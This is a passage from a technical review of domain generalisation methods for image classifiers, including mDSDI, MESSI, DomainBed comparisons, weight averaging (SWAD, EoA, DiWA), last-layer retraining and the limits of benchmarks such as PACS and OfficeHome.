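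The masks specialised in their own domains. With AlexNet and clip art as the hidden domain, the mask for photographs classified 68.6 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 60.4 to 65.3 per cent for the other masks. On the hidden clip art, the mask for quick drawings was the best single mask, at 50.3 per cent, and the average over all five masks scored 50.1 per cent. Averaging therefore made it unnecessary to know which mask was best, but combining cues from several domains was no more accurate than using the best mask.

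Chattopadhyay and colleagues also varied the weight of the overlap penalty from 0 to 1. At the weight they used for their main results, masks still had about 92 per cent of their active neurons in common in the two cases they examined. The highest weights made the masks more specific to their domains, reducing this overlap to below 60 per cent for some targets, but accuracy on the hidden domain hardly changed.

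This leaves the source of DMG's gain unclear. Randomly switching neurons off, called dropout, is a well-known way to reduce overfitting. The ResNet baselines did not use it, but the AlexNet baseline did, so randomness alone cannot explain the gain over AlexNet, although learning the probabilities might. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test a single learned mask shared by all domains, which would have shown whether the gain depends on having a separate mask for each domain.

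### A matched branch and a free branch

mDSDI, the method of Bui and colleagues, separates the features explicitly. One encoder, Q, produces the matched features Z_I, and another, R, produces the domain-specific features Z_S. A classifier F receives both. Training combines four losses:

- the usual label loss, which updates both encoders and the classifier;
- the loss of a domain classifier D_I on Z_I, which Q tries to increase, as in DANN;
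- the loss of a second domain classifier D_S on Z_S, which R tries to reduce;
- a penalty on the covariance between Z_I and Z_S, so that the second set of features does not simply repeat the first.

In one formula, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, training looks for

$$\min_{Q,R,F,D_S}\;\max_{D_I}\;\;L_{\text{label}}-\lambda_1 L_{\text{domain}}(D_I,Q)+\lambda_2 L_{\text{domain}}(D_S,R)+\lambda_3\|\mathrm{Cov}(Z_I,Z_S)\|$$

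The shape of the animal should end up in Z_I and the sea in Z_S. F uses both, so its input as a whole still differs between domains, and the error bounds for matched features do not apply to F.

The covariance penalty removes only linear relationships. If a matched feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a domain-specific feature is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. Bui and colleagues list non-linear independence as one of the remaining problems. Their penalty also needs a lot of memory. With ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features, they report using around 30 gigabytes on PACS.

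#### Choosing domain-specific features by meta-learning

A feature can reveal the domain without helping to predict the class. Film grain identifies a photograph, for example, but says nothing about whether it shows a dog. To favour features that help in new domains, Bui and colleagues add a meta-learning step, in which each source domain in turn plays the part of the unseen target:

1. Take a trial gradient step for R and F on the other source domains.
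2. Measure the label loss of the changed network on the domain left out.
3. Change the original parameters of R and F so that this loss becomes smaller.

Q stays fixed during this step, because its features should already be the same in every domain.

A first-order approximation shows which features benefit. Let g_A be the gradient on the other domains, g_B the gradient on the domain left out, L_B the loss there before the trial step, and η the size of the step. The loss afterwards is approximately

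$$L_B-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$$

The loss on the left-out domain after the trial step is lower when the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning that learning from some domains also helps in another. If both paintings and photographs show fish in the sea, learning to use the sea in paintings lowers the loss on photographs, and the step strengthens that feature. But if only the photographs have backgrounds, the sea is missing either from the domains used for the trial step or from the domain left out, so the step provides no evidence for it. Meta-learning can therefore support a cue that two or more source domains share, but not one that occurs in a single domain.

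### How much label information matching loses

Bui and colleagues justify the second branch with a theorem about exactly such cues. Let X₁ be an image from the first source domain and X₂ an image from the second. Let Z* be a representation of X₁ that keeps everything in it that helps to predict X₂, and as little else as possible. Finally, let

$$\varepsilon=I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$$

be the information about the label that X₁ contains and X₂ lacks. The theorem is that

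$$I(X_1;Y)=I(Z^*;Y)+\varepsilon$$

so a representation that keeps only what the domains share loses ε.

The proof splits the label information in Z* into a part that X₂ also contains and a part that X₂ lacks. The first part is all the label information that the two images share, I(X₁;Y) − ε. Bui and colleagues argue that the second part is zero, because Z* contains nothing that is absent from X₂.

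Suppose there are four equally common classes: house dogs, wild dogs, river fish and sea fish. A sketch shows only whether the animal is a dog or a fish, which is one bit of information about the class. A photograph also shows the background, which adds a second bit by distinguishing house dogs from wild dogs and river fish from sea fish. The shared representation keeps the first bit and loses the second, as the theorem predicts.

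The second half of the proof works only if X₂ completely determines Z*, which is true in the example with four classes but not in every case. Suppose that the only classes are dog and fish, in equal numbers, that every photograph reveals the class, and that half of the sketches are too rough to reveal it. The photograph then contains one bit, and ε is half a bit because the sketch leaves the class open half the time. To keep everything that helps predict the sketch, Z* must record whether the photograph shows a dog or a fish, which a rough sketch does not determine. Z* therefore keeps the whole bit, which is more than the half bit the theorem allows.

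The theorem also assumes that images from two domains are paired views of the same thing, such as a photograph and a sketch of one animal. In domain generalisation, the photographs and sketches usually show different animals. Adversarial matching compares the overall distributions of the two domains without pairing individual images, so the matched branch of mDSDI does not necessarily learn Z*.

Even where the equation holds, it concerns only labels in the source domains. Bui and colleagues leave for future work a theory of when the extra information hurts performance in the target domain.

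### Digits on coloured backgrounds

To test the value of domain-specific features, Bui and colleagues built Background-Colored-MNIST. Its three source domains contain red, green and blue digits respectively, with 1,000 training images each. Within each source domain, each digit class has its own background colour. The target domain contains 10,000 images of orange digits, and each class has a background similar to the one it had in one of the source domains, so both shape and background help to identify the digit. The table shows accuracy on the target domain, in per cent.

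| Version of mDSDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matched branch only | 65.7 |
| Matched branch only, with meta-learning | 63.6 |
| Domain-specific branch only | 70.7 |
| Domain-specific branch only, with meta-learning | 75.3 |
| Both branches, no meta-learning | 80.4 |
| Both branches, meta-learning on the matched one | 79.0 |
| Both branches, meta-learning on both | 82.1 |
| Full method without the covariance penalty | 81.4 |
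| Full method | 89.7 |

The two branches together did much better than either alone. Meta-learning helped the domain-specific branch but slightly harmed the branch with matched features. This fits the idea that only features that vary across domains need to adapt.

The comparison omits ordinary training, which can use both shape and background. The experiment therefore shows that discarding the background lowers accuracy when the background helps, but it doesn't show that a network needs separate branches to keep it. Bui and colleagues also designed the target domain to favour using the background. When they gave the digit 1 in the target the yellow background that had belonged to the digit 2 in a source domain, accuracy on the digit 1 fell by 40 per cent.

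On seven standard datasets, with settings chosen on source data, mDSDI averaged 67.9 per cent accuracy, CORAL 67.5 and ordinary training 66.6. The results for each hidden domain are more informative than the averages. On OfficeHome, mDSDI beat ordinary training by 6.8 points on art and 3.8 on photographs, where the background often helps identify the object. On product pictures and clip art, which mostly lack such backgrounds, the two methods were within 0.3 points. On DomainNet, mDSDI's gains over ordinary training were 4.0 points on clip art, 3.3 on photographs and 2.7 on paintings, but at most 0.6 on sketches, quick drawings and infographics.

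We would expect this pattern if backgrounds help. But CORAL, which has no domain-specific branch, also beat ordinary training on OfficeHome's art by 4.0 points and on its photographs by 1.8, so part of the gain must have another cause. On Colored MNIST with the colour reversed, mDSDI scored 10.1 per cent, about the same as ordinary training. Its meta-learning step could not identify colour as misleading, because colour helped in both source domains.

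### Matching within groups of domains

A feature can be common to several source domains without being common to all. Paintings and photographs may show the sea when sketches and quick drawings do not. In the preprint that contains the theorem about adding domains to a matched set, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues propose matching only within such groups. Their method, MESSI, has one representation Z^(m) for each group m. If S is the group to which an image belongs, the requirement is

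$$I\big(Z^{(m)};D\mid Y,\,S=m\big)=0$$

Among the images in group m, the features of each class must have the same distribution in every domain. A group of paintings and photographs could keep the sea as a feature, as long as it appears equally often in paintings of fish and photographs of fish.

The model isn't given the groups, so MESSI approximates them with a mixture of six experts on top of DeiT, a pretrained image network. DeiT turns an image into a feature vector u. A router converts u into six weights π₁, …, π₆ that add up to 1, each expert computes a vector Z^(m) from u, and the classifier receives the weighted sum of these vectors. The router doesn't receive the domain label, so the same procedure works on images from an unseen domain.

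#### A matching loss that depends on the router

During training, the router's weights also determine how strongly each expert matches each pair of domains. Let ρ be the average weight that expert m receives on images of class c from domain i, and ρ′ the same average for domain j. The matching loss is

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j}\sigma(4\rho)\,\sigma(4\rho')\;W\big(Z^{(m)}_{i,c},\,Z^{(m)}_{j,c}\big)$$

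where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). W measures the difference between the two sets of features by optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one set of points onto the other. Suppose that, on a single feature, two photographed dogs lie at 0 and 2 and two painted dogs at 1 and 5. Moving 0 to 1 and 2 to 5 costs (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, while the opposite pairing costs (5² + 1²)/2 = 13, so the distance is 5. MESSI adds a small term that makes the best pairing easier to compute.

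The loss is less selective than the definition. For dogs in photographs and paintings, the weight on the pair of domains is 0.96 if an expert handles all the dogs from both, 0.49 if it handles all the photographed dogs and none of the painted ones, and 0.25 if it handles neither. Every expert therefore matches every pair of domains to some extent, including pairs outside its group.

Three further losses, or regularisers, shape the division of labour:

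- The confidence loss is the average entropy of the router's weights. It is 1.79 if all six experts get equal weight on every image and 0 if each image goes to a single expert.
- The balance loss adds up the squared differences between each expert's average weight and one sixth. It is 0 if the experts share the data equally.
- The diversity loss penalises correlation between the experts' outputs, so that they do not all compute the same features.

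#### Results on four standard datasets

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues tested MESSI with DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, and selected each model using source data. The table shows some of their results, as accuracy in per cent. MMD marks a less computationally demanding version of MESSI that replaces optimal transport with maximum mean discrepancy. GMoE is an earlier mixture of experts on the same backbone.

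| Method | Backbone | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 59.8 |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 66.0 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary training | DeiT-S | 86.2 | 72.2 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GMoE | DeiT-S | 87.3 | 73.5 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 64.2 |
| MESSI, MMD | DeiT-S | 89.3 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
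| MESSI, optimal transport | DeiT-S | 90.9 | 76.1 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 66.2 |

With optimal transport, MESSI beat ordinary training on the same backbone by 4.3 points on average and GMoE by 2.0. MESSI had about 15 per cent fewer parameters than GMoE, so a larger model does not explain the difference between them.

The table is a poor guide to how MESSI compares with ordinary matching, because MESSI and CORAL use different backbones. CORAL's score is also uncertain. It is 1.7 points below ordinary training in the table, but more than a point above it in Bui and colleagues' results, which use the same four datasets, the same backbone for CORAL and the same rule for choosing models.

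MESSI scored higher than GMoE on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures with 243 source locations and 182 species. At unseen locations, MESSI's macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every species equally, was 33.2 and GMoE's was 26.7. At familiar locations, the scores were 51.1 and 47.3. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues did not include ordinary training or global matching in this test.

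### Whether MESSI's gain comes from matching

On PACS, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues compared several objectives using the same six experts:

| Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No matching and no regularisers | 89.1 |
| Matching all pairs of domains within each class | 87.1 |
| Matching random subsets | 87.0 |
| Routed matching that ignores class | 88.2 |
| Routed matching without the confidence and balance losses | 89.0 |
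| Full method | 90.9 |

They conclude that matching everywhere, or in random places, lowers accuracy, and that the benefit depends on where the model matches. But the version with global matching also includes the regularisers, so the model without either is the wrong baseline for it. An appendix supplies the missing comparison:

| | No matching | Routed matching |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisers | 89.1 | 88.6 |
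| All three regularisers | 86.9 | 90.9 |

Routed matching and the regularisers improve on the plain mixture only when they are used together. Matching alone lowers the score by half a point and the regularisers alone lower it by 2.2 points, but the two together raise it by 1.8. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues credit matching with most of the gain, because removing it from the full method lowers the score by 4.0 points. However, more than half of that drop comes from the harm the regularisers do without matching.

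Against the fair baseline of 86.9 per cent, global matching neither helped nor hurt here. Routed matching did 3.8 points better than global matching with the same regularisers, which supports the claim that the choice of what to match matters, unless the two also differed in how strongly they matched features. If global matching gave every pair a weight of 1 in every expert, it matched more strongly overall.

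#### Signs that one expert did most of the work

Other figures cast doubt on whether the experts formed groups at all. On PACS, the standard deviation of the six experts' average weights was 0.36. It would be 0.37 or 0.41, depending on the formula used, if one expert received every image, and at most 0.26 if two experts shared the images equally. So one expert probably handled at least about 90% of the images. If so, MESSI matched all the source domains within that expert, which is close to the global matching it was meant to replace.

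Nguyen, Tran and colleagues also report that the pair weights under MESSI have a correlation of −0.20 with those under global matching on all four datasets, and they take this as evidence that MESSI learns a different structure. But this is exactly the correlation that results if each model sends everything to one of six experts and the two models favour different experts. The experts are numbered arbitrarily, so that difference would not show that the structures differ.

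This explanation is an inference from summary figures, and one of them fits it poorly. On OfficeHome, 38 per cent of MESSI's experts received almost no weight, but if a single expert dominated, five out of six, or 83 per cent, would receive almost none. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues also concluded from plots of the routing that different classes tend to use different experts.

### Cost and conditions for failure

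MESSI with optimal transport took 12.4 times as long to train on PACS as ordinary training, and the version with MMD took 4.2 times as long. Ordinary training used a ResNet-50, so these figures also reflect the change of backbone. Compared with GMoE on the same backbone, the two versions took about 6.1 and 2.1 times as long. MESSI takes longer because it compares sets of features for each expert, class and pair of domains. On PACS, with six experts, seven classes and three pairs of source domains, it can make 126 comparisons in one training step, and optimal transport needs repeated calculations for each. At test time, MESSI does no matching and is slightly faster than GMoE.

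The version that uses less computation loses most of the benefit. It scored 89.3 per cent on PACS, only 0.2 points more than the plain mixture without matching, and its average over the four datasets was almost the same as GMoE's.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues expect MESSI to do badly when there are few source domains, when classes are rare or when the router fails to specialise, because the estimated differences between domains become noisy and provide little guidance. On DomainNet, a batch has only 32 images from each domain. If the classes were equally common, much of the matching would compare one image with one other image.

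If a single representation already works in every domain, dividing the data among experts adds complexity and uses the data less efficiently. The data also generally do not determine which groups the router should find, so its groups may have no meaningful interpretation.

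## The case that ordinary training is enough, and what the benchmarks can show

A new method can appear to beat ordinary training because the ordinary model in the comparison is weak, as it was in DMG's comparison on PACS. Supporters of ordinary training argue that feature matching and per-domain experts would lose most of their lead if every method started from the same backbone, used the same image distortions and received the same amount of tuning.

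### Nine methods under the same conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this in 2020 with DomainBed. They compared ordinary training with eight other methods, four of which match features: DANN, class-conditional DANN, CORAL and MMD. The seven datasets were PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita, DomainNet, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, in which each domain shows handwritten digits turned by a different angle. On the photographs and drawings, every method started from the same ResNet-50 backbone and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes in training.

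For each method and each hidden domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the matching penalty, and trained a model with each. They then repeated the whole study twice more with new random choices, which brought the total to 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 models in three ways:

- Source validation sets aside 20 per cent of each source domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on this data. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
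- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each source domain in turn, then retrains on all of them with the best settings. It assumes that the source and target domains come from one population of domains.
- Target validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled data from the target. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it only to see how much better selection could help. They allow one look at the target data per combination of settings.

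The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets, in per cent.

| Way of choosing the model | Ordinary training | DANN | CORAL | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 61.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Target validation | 68.9 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the model. Their ordinary models also beat the best earlier results in their comparison, for example by 67.5 to 65.5 per cent on OfficeHome. They think this was partly due to their larger backbone, since most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18. They say their result does not refute the earlier work, because those methods might improve in the same way.

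None of the nine methods trains an expert for each domain, so DomainBed mainly provides evidence about matching. There is less evidence about experts. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) lists published results for two methods with domain-specific parts, alongside its own results for ordinary training. DMG scored 0.8 points below ordinary training on PACS and 0.4 below on DomainNet. DSON, which gives each domain its own normalisation, scored 86.6 per cent on PACS, about two points above ordinary training. But the developers of DMG and DSON tuned their own methods, so the comparison is not equal.

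"Ordinary training" in DomainBed also includes some knowledge about which features are unreliable. It turns one image in ten grey and randomly alters the colours of the rest, which discourages the network from relying on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such distortions as a way of removing features. They left them out on the two digit datasets, where the misleading feature is known in advance and a distortion chosen to remove it would defeat the purpose of the test.

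### Choosing settings without target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings, because that choice, like the method, depends on an assumption about the target. Their results for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, show how much the choice can matter. IRM is designed to learn a representation on which the same final classifier is best in every source domain. On Colored MNIST, it averaged 70.2 per cent accuracy with target validation, compared with 58.5 for ordinary training. With source validation, the two were about level, with IRM at 51.8 and ordinary training at 52.0. Some of the 20 combinations of settings for IRM evidently reduced the reliance on colour, but accuracy on the source domains did not identify them.

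Better model selection would have helped ordinary training much more on two of the datasets than on the other five. Selecting models with validation data from the target domain raised accuracy by 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and 5.5 on TerraIncognita, but by at most 1.4 on any of the others.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did worse than source validation, although it seems closer to the real task. Most of the difference for ordinary training comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0 to 34.2 per cent. That dataset has three domains, so with one hidden for testing and another held out for validation, the method selects settings by how well they work with a single training domain.

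### Why CORAL's lead changes from table to table

CORAL and ordinary training score almost the same in the 2020 results. Later papers often show CORAL clearly ahead, although they take its score from the same study. Averaging over the five datasets those papers use, which leave out the two sets of digits, helps explain the difference. The figures come from source validation.

| Figures | Ordinary training | CORAL |
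|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, 2020 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| DomainBed, as later papers quote it | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| New runs for SWAD | 64.2 | – |
| New runs for EoA | 64.0 | – |
| New runs for DiWA | 64.6 | – |

SWAD, EoA and DiWA all average models. Cha and colleagues developed SWAD. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced EoA, and *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiWA.

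The figures in the second row probably come from a later edition of the DomainBed study. From the first row to the second, the score for ordinary training fell by half a point and CORAL's rose by about as much, so CORAL's lead grew from 0.3 to 1.2 points. Some of this change may be chance, since the later score for ordinary training on TerraIncognita has a standard error of 1.8 points.

The new runs narrow or close the gap between CORAL and ordinary training, partly because ordinary training ran for longer on DomainNet. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's 5,000 training steps were too few for that dataset and used 15,000 instead. This raised ordinary training's score on it from 40.9 to 44.0 per cent, which adds 0.6 points to the five-dataset average. The CORAL figure in their table comes from the shorter training. On the other four datasets, CORAL's later score is 1.1 points above ordinary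 training in the SWAD runs and 0.6 points above it in the DiWA runs.

CORAL may therefore have a small advantage on these datasets, but it is no larger than the differences between separate attempts at ordinary training, whose scores range from 63.3 to 64.6. DANN scores 0.7 points below ordinary training in both editions.

### Averaging a network over its training run

The largest gains on these five datasets in the years after DomainBed came from methods that neither match features nor train domain experts. SWAD trains one network on the pooled data and averages its parameters over many training steps. The average includes every step from when the loss on held-out source data stops falling until it has clearly risen again.

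SWAD averaged 66.9 per cent on the five datasets. Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points over ordinary training, using DomainBed's later figure as the baseline. The gain is 2.7 points over their own ordinary runs, which, like SWAD, were trained for longer on DomainNet.

They explain the gain by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The idea is that moving to a new domain changes the loss a little everywhere, which does less damage in the middle of a wide valley than on its edge. They prove a bound of the form

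$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta)\;<\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}L_{\text{source}}(\theta+\Delta)\;+\;\frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\text{Div}(D_i,\text{target})\;+\;\text{(sampling error)}$$

which holds with high probability. The first term is the worst source loss within a distance γ of the chosen parameters θ, and it is small if the solution is flat. Div is twice the largest difference between two domains in the probability of any event.

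Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does not affect the second term, so it does not control the error due to the shift itself. They also point out that SAM, which looks for flat solutions directly, averages only 64.5 per cent. Flatness measurements by Cha and colleagues on PACS partly answer the point about SAM, because SWAD's solutions were flatter than SAM's.

Averaging also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between source and target accuracy at different points within a run, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.03 and 0.30 for the four locations of TerraIncognita, so picking the step with the best source accuracy was little better than picking one at random. When they kept a running average of the parameters, starting near the beginning of the run, the correlations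 rose to between 0.52 and 0.90. This simple moving average reached 66.5 per cent on the five datasets and needs none of the three extra settings that SWAD uses to decide when to start and stop averaging.

### Combining several runs

EoA, the ensemble of averages, trains six networks in separate runs, averages the parameters within each run, and then averages the six networks' outputs on each test image. It scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 66.8 for an ensemble of six networks without averaged parameters and 64.0 for a single ordinary network.

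DiWA averages the parameters of different runs, so only one network is needed at test time. This does not work for arbitrary networks, because two of them may compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, and a network halfway between them would compute nothing useful. Ramé and colleagues therefore start every run from the same pretrained network and the same classifier, and keep the settings within a moderate range. When they used extreme settings or different initial classifiers, the averaged network could do worse than the individual networks.

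With 60 runs, DiWA also scored 68.0 per cent. Part of this comes from a better starting point, because the classifier was first trained alone, with the encoder fixed. Ordinary training from the same starting point scored 65.6 per cent, so the averaging added 2.4 points.

#### The variance argument

Arpit and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues both explain these gains by the way errors cancel. Suppose that the loss is the squared error, and that M networks differ only in random details such as the order of the training images. The expected error of their average in the target is approximately

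$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance is how much a single run's prediction varies around that average, and the covariance is how far two runs' predictions deviate from it in the same direction. Averaging the networks' parameters adds a further error that grows with the distance between the networks.

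If the squared bias is 0.04, the variance 0.06 and the covariance 0.02, a single network has an error of 0.10. Averaging 20 networks reduces the error to 0.04 + 0.003 + 0.019 = 0.062, and averaging 60 reduces it to 0.061. Beyond that, only networks whose mistakes differ more would help, which is why DiWA varies the settings from run to run.

Ramé and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions about the network, that the variance in predictions across training runs grows with the maximum mean discrepancy between the source and target images. The training data constrain predictions less on unfamiliar images, so those predictions differ more from run to run. Averaging across runs helps in such cases, as when one run classifies a sketch as a horse and another classifies it as a dog.

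Averaging does not remove bias that the runs share. If every run learns to associate the sea with fish, every run will misclassify the dog in the surf, and so will the average. Ramé and colleagues prove that the bias grows when the link between inputs and labels changes, and they report that weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST. Its success on the other datasets therefore suggests that changes in appearance matter more there than misleading features do.

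#### How these ensembles differ from domain experts

Unlike a domain expert, each network in EoA or DiWA learns from all the source domains, and the networks differ only in their settings and the randomness of training. Every network has the same weight on every image, so there is no router. The method doesn't need domain labels, although the standard procedure uses them to put equal numbers of images from each domain in every batch.

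Part of the advantage of DAEL and DMG over a single network could come from averaging several predictions, which lowers variance, rather than from specialising in each domain. The fairest baseline for such a method is an ensemble of the same number of networks, each trained on the pooled data.

Matching can still improve accuracy when networks are averaged, but by less. CORAL with SWAD scored 67.3 per cent, 0.4 points more than ordinary training with SWAD. On the art domain of OfficeHome, a single CORAL network beat a single ordinary one by 1.5 points, while averages of 20 networks differed by 0.4 points. The best result there came from averaging networks trained with different objectives, some with matching and some without. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety among the networks.

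### Whether the last layer is at fault

Matching, experts and averaging usually change the whole network. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether that is necessary. A network may do badly in a new domain because its features are poor, or because its last layer uses good features in the wrong way. To find out which, they did the following:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the source domains in the ordinary way.
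2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain the last layer on labelled data from the source domains and the target domain together.
4. Measure accuracy on other images from the target.

They call the third step cheating. They also trained a whole network on source and target data together to estimate the accuracy one could reach without any shift.

Retraining the last layer raised target accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 per cent over the best existing methods. It usually came close to retraining the whole network, though the gap was about 5 points on a few domains. The same cheating did not guarantee good results when the backbone had not trained on the source domains, so ordinary training on those domains had made the features more useful in an unseen domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the last layer.

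The test shows that the features contain the information needed in the target domain, but not that anyone could find the right last layer without target labels. Suppose the features encode both the animal's shape and the sea. A few labelled photographs of dogs in the surf would train the last layer to ignore the sea, but nothing in the source data would train it to do so.

The same result has also appeared with feature matching. In Johansson and colleagues' experiment with missing digits, DANN learned good features too, and only its classifier was wrong. The last-layer evidence weakens the claim that a model must match features across domains to learn useful ones, but it does not show that ordinary features are better than matched ones.

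#### How much a better last layer gains without target data

Rosenfeld and colleagues also propose a method, DARE, for training the last layer on source data alone. For each source domain e, with feature mean μ_e and covariance matrix Σ_e, it rescales the frozen features x to

$$\Sigma_e^{-1/2}(x-\mu_e)$$

so that every feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain, and no two features are correlated. A feature that varies twice as much in photographs as in sketches thus ends up on the same scale in both. Since the target's mean is unknown, training also requires the classifier to give every class equal probability at each source domain's mean. At test time, DARE uses the average of the source domains' rescalings.

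DARE is a form of matching, since it gives the domains' features the same mean and covariance. But CORAL changes the encoder, which can remove a feature. DARE adjusts each domain separately after the features have been learned, so it can keep features that vary between domains.

DARE gained 3.2 points on OfficeHome, 2.3 on DomainNet and 1.0 on PACS, and lost 0.2 on VLCS, compared with an ordinary last layer on the same features. The three gains are useful but far smaller than those from fitting the last layer with labels from the target domain, so most of the improvement that a better last layer could bring still depends on those labels.

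### The effect of the backbone and its pretraining data

A better backbone raises accuracy by more than most methods do. Arpit and colleagues ran ordinary training from three different starting points. The table compares its average accuracy on the five datasets, in per cent, with that of EoA.

| Backbone | Parameters | Pretraining images | Ordinary training | EoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | ImageNet (about 1.2 million) | 64.0 | 68.0 |
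| ResNeXt-50 | 25 million | 1 billion from Instagram, plus ImageNet | 67.7 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 81 million | 3.6 billion from Instagram | 70.6 | 76.6 |

The first two networks are about the same size, so most of the 3.7-point gap between them comes from the pretraining, though the newer design may also contribute. The gap is three times CORAL's largest lead over ordinary training in DomainBed. Averaging was still useful with better backbones, as EoA's lead grew from 4 to 6 points. It is less clear whether other methods still help. MESSI beat ordinary training by 4.3 points on a newer backbone, but its controls don't establish why.

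Results also depend on how a team trains. Arpit and colleagues quote another team's result of 68.0 per cent for ordinary training with the same RegNetY backbone, 2.6 points below their own.

Pretraining also raises the question of whether the hidden domain is really unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the problem does not mention pretrained weights, and that a fair test should limit the risk of leaking information about the test domain. When researchers hide the photographs in PACS, the network has already learned from more than a million labelled photographs in ImageNet. Accuracy on the hidden photographs is close to 98 per cent, perhaps because of this pretraining, though photographs may also be easier to classify. The few billion Instagram pictures used to pretrain some networks very probably include paintings,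 cartoons and sketches as well.

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' control, a new last layer on the untouched backbone did poorly even with target labels, which suggests that ImageNet pretraining alone does not solve these benchmarks. This may not hold for backbones trained on billions of images. If such a backbone already handles sketches well, holding out sketches no longer tests generalisation to a new domain, and matching or experts have little left to improve. Comparisons between methods on the same backbone are still fair, but only in that all the methods start with the same advantage. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tries to make a domain unseen again by making CLIP unlearn DomainNet.

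### Too few domains to measure reliability

The five standard datasets have only four to six domains each, and the leave-one-domain-out test evaluates each trained model on just one new domain. The four accuracies for PACS come from four models with different training data, so they do not show how much any one model's accuracy would vary across new domains.

For many uses this variation is what matters. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that a good average can hide failure in a large share of domains, while preparing for the worst possible domain makes a model too cautious. They propose to minimise the error that a model stays below in a chosen fraction α of domains:

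$$\min_{f,\,t}\;t\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr_{e}\{R_e(f)\le t\}\ge\alpha$$

Here R_e(f) is the error of model f in a domain e drawn at random. Suppose one model has an error of 10 per cent in 16 of 20 hospitals and 50 per cent in the other four, while a second has an error of 20 per cent in all of them. The first has the lower average error, 18 per cent against 20. But with α = 0.9 the relevant errors are 50 and 20 per cent, so the second model is preferable.

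A benchmark with four domains cannot tell these two models apart reliably. Four hospitals drawn at random from the 20 would have a 38 per cent chance of including none of the four bad ones. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is tight only with many domains. Collections such as iWildCam, which has hundreds of camera traps, are better suited to this test.

### Datasets in which the style changes but does not mislead

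DomainBed's finding would mean most if its datasets contained features that help in the source domains and mislead in the target domain, but apart from Colored MNIST, they may contain few. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work which found that in all five standard datasets, the domains differ mainly in appearance rather than in the link between features and labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether the tasks are realistic, since someone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label some. They suggest medical images from different hospitals, or driving in different cities, as more useful tests.

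Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a benchmark cannot test robustness to spurious features if models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. On Colored MNIST, a model that switches from shape to colour gains 10 points of accuracy in the source domains and loses 65 in the target. Where a misleading feature matters this much, the models that do best in the sources should do worst in the target. If the same models do best in both, what they learned from the sources was mostly useful. A method that discards features can only do worse on such a benchmark, and ordinary training has an advantage because it maximises source accuracy.

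A strong correlation between source and target accuracy shows only that the benchmark did not separate the models by their use of misleading features, which may still be present. For example, if all the models rely on the background to the same extent and differ only in how well they recognise shapes, their source and target accuracies will rise together even though the background harms them all.

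A weak correlation between source and target accuracy can also mislead. In single training runs on TerraIncognita, the two were nearly unrelated, but they became strongly correlated once Arpit and colleagues averaged the networks' parameters. Much of the mismatch was therefore probably random variation rather than a sign that the networks were picking up misleading features. On PACS, Cha and colleagues found that CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised source accuracy from 96.6 to 97.6 per cent but lowered target accuracy from 85.3 to 83.8. These changes are hard to interpret because they are small and source accuracy was already close to the maximum.

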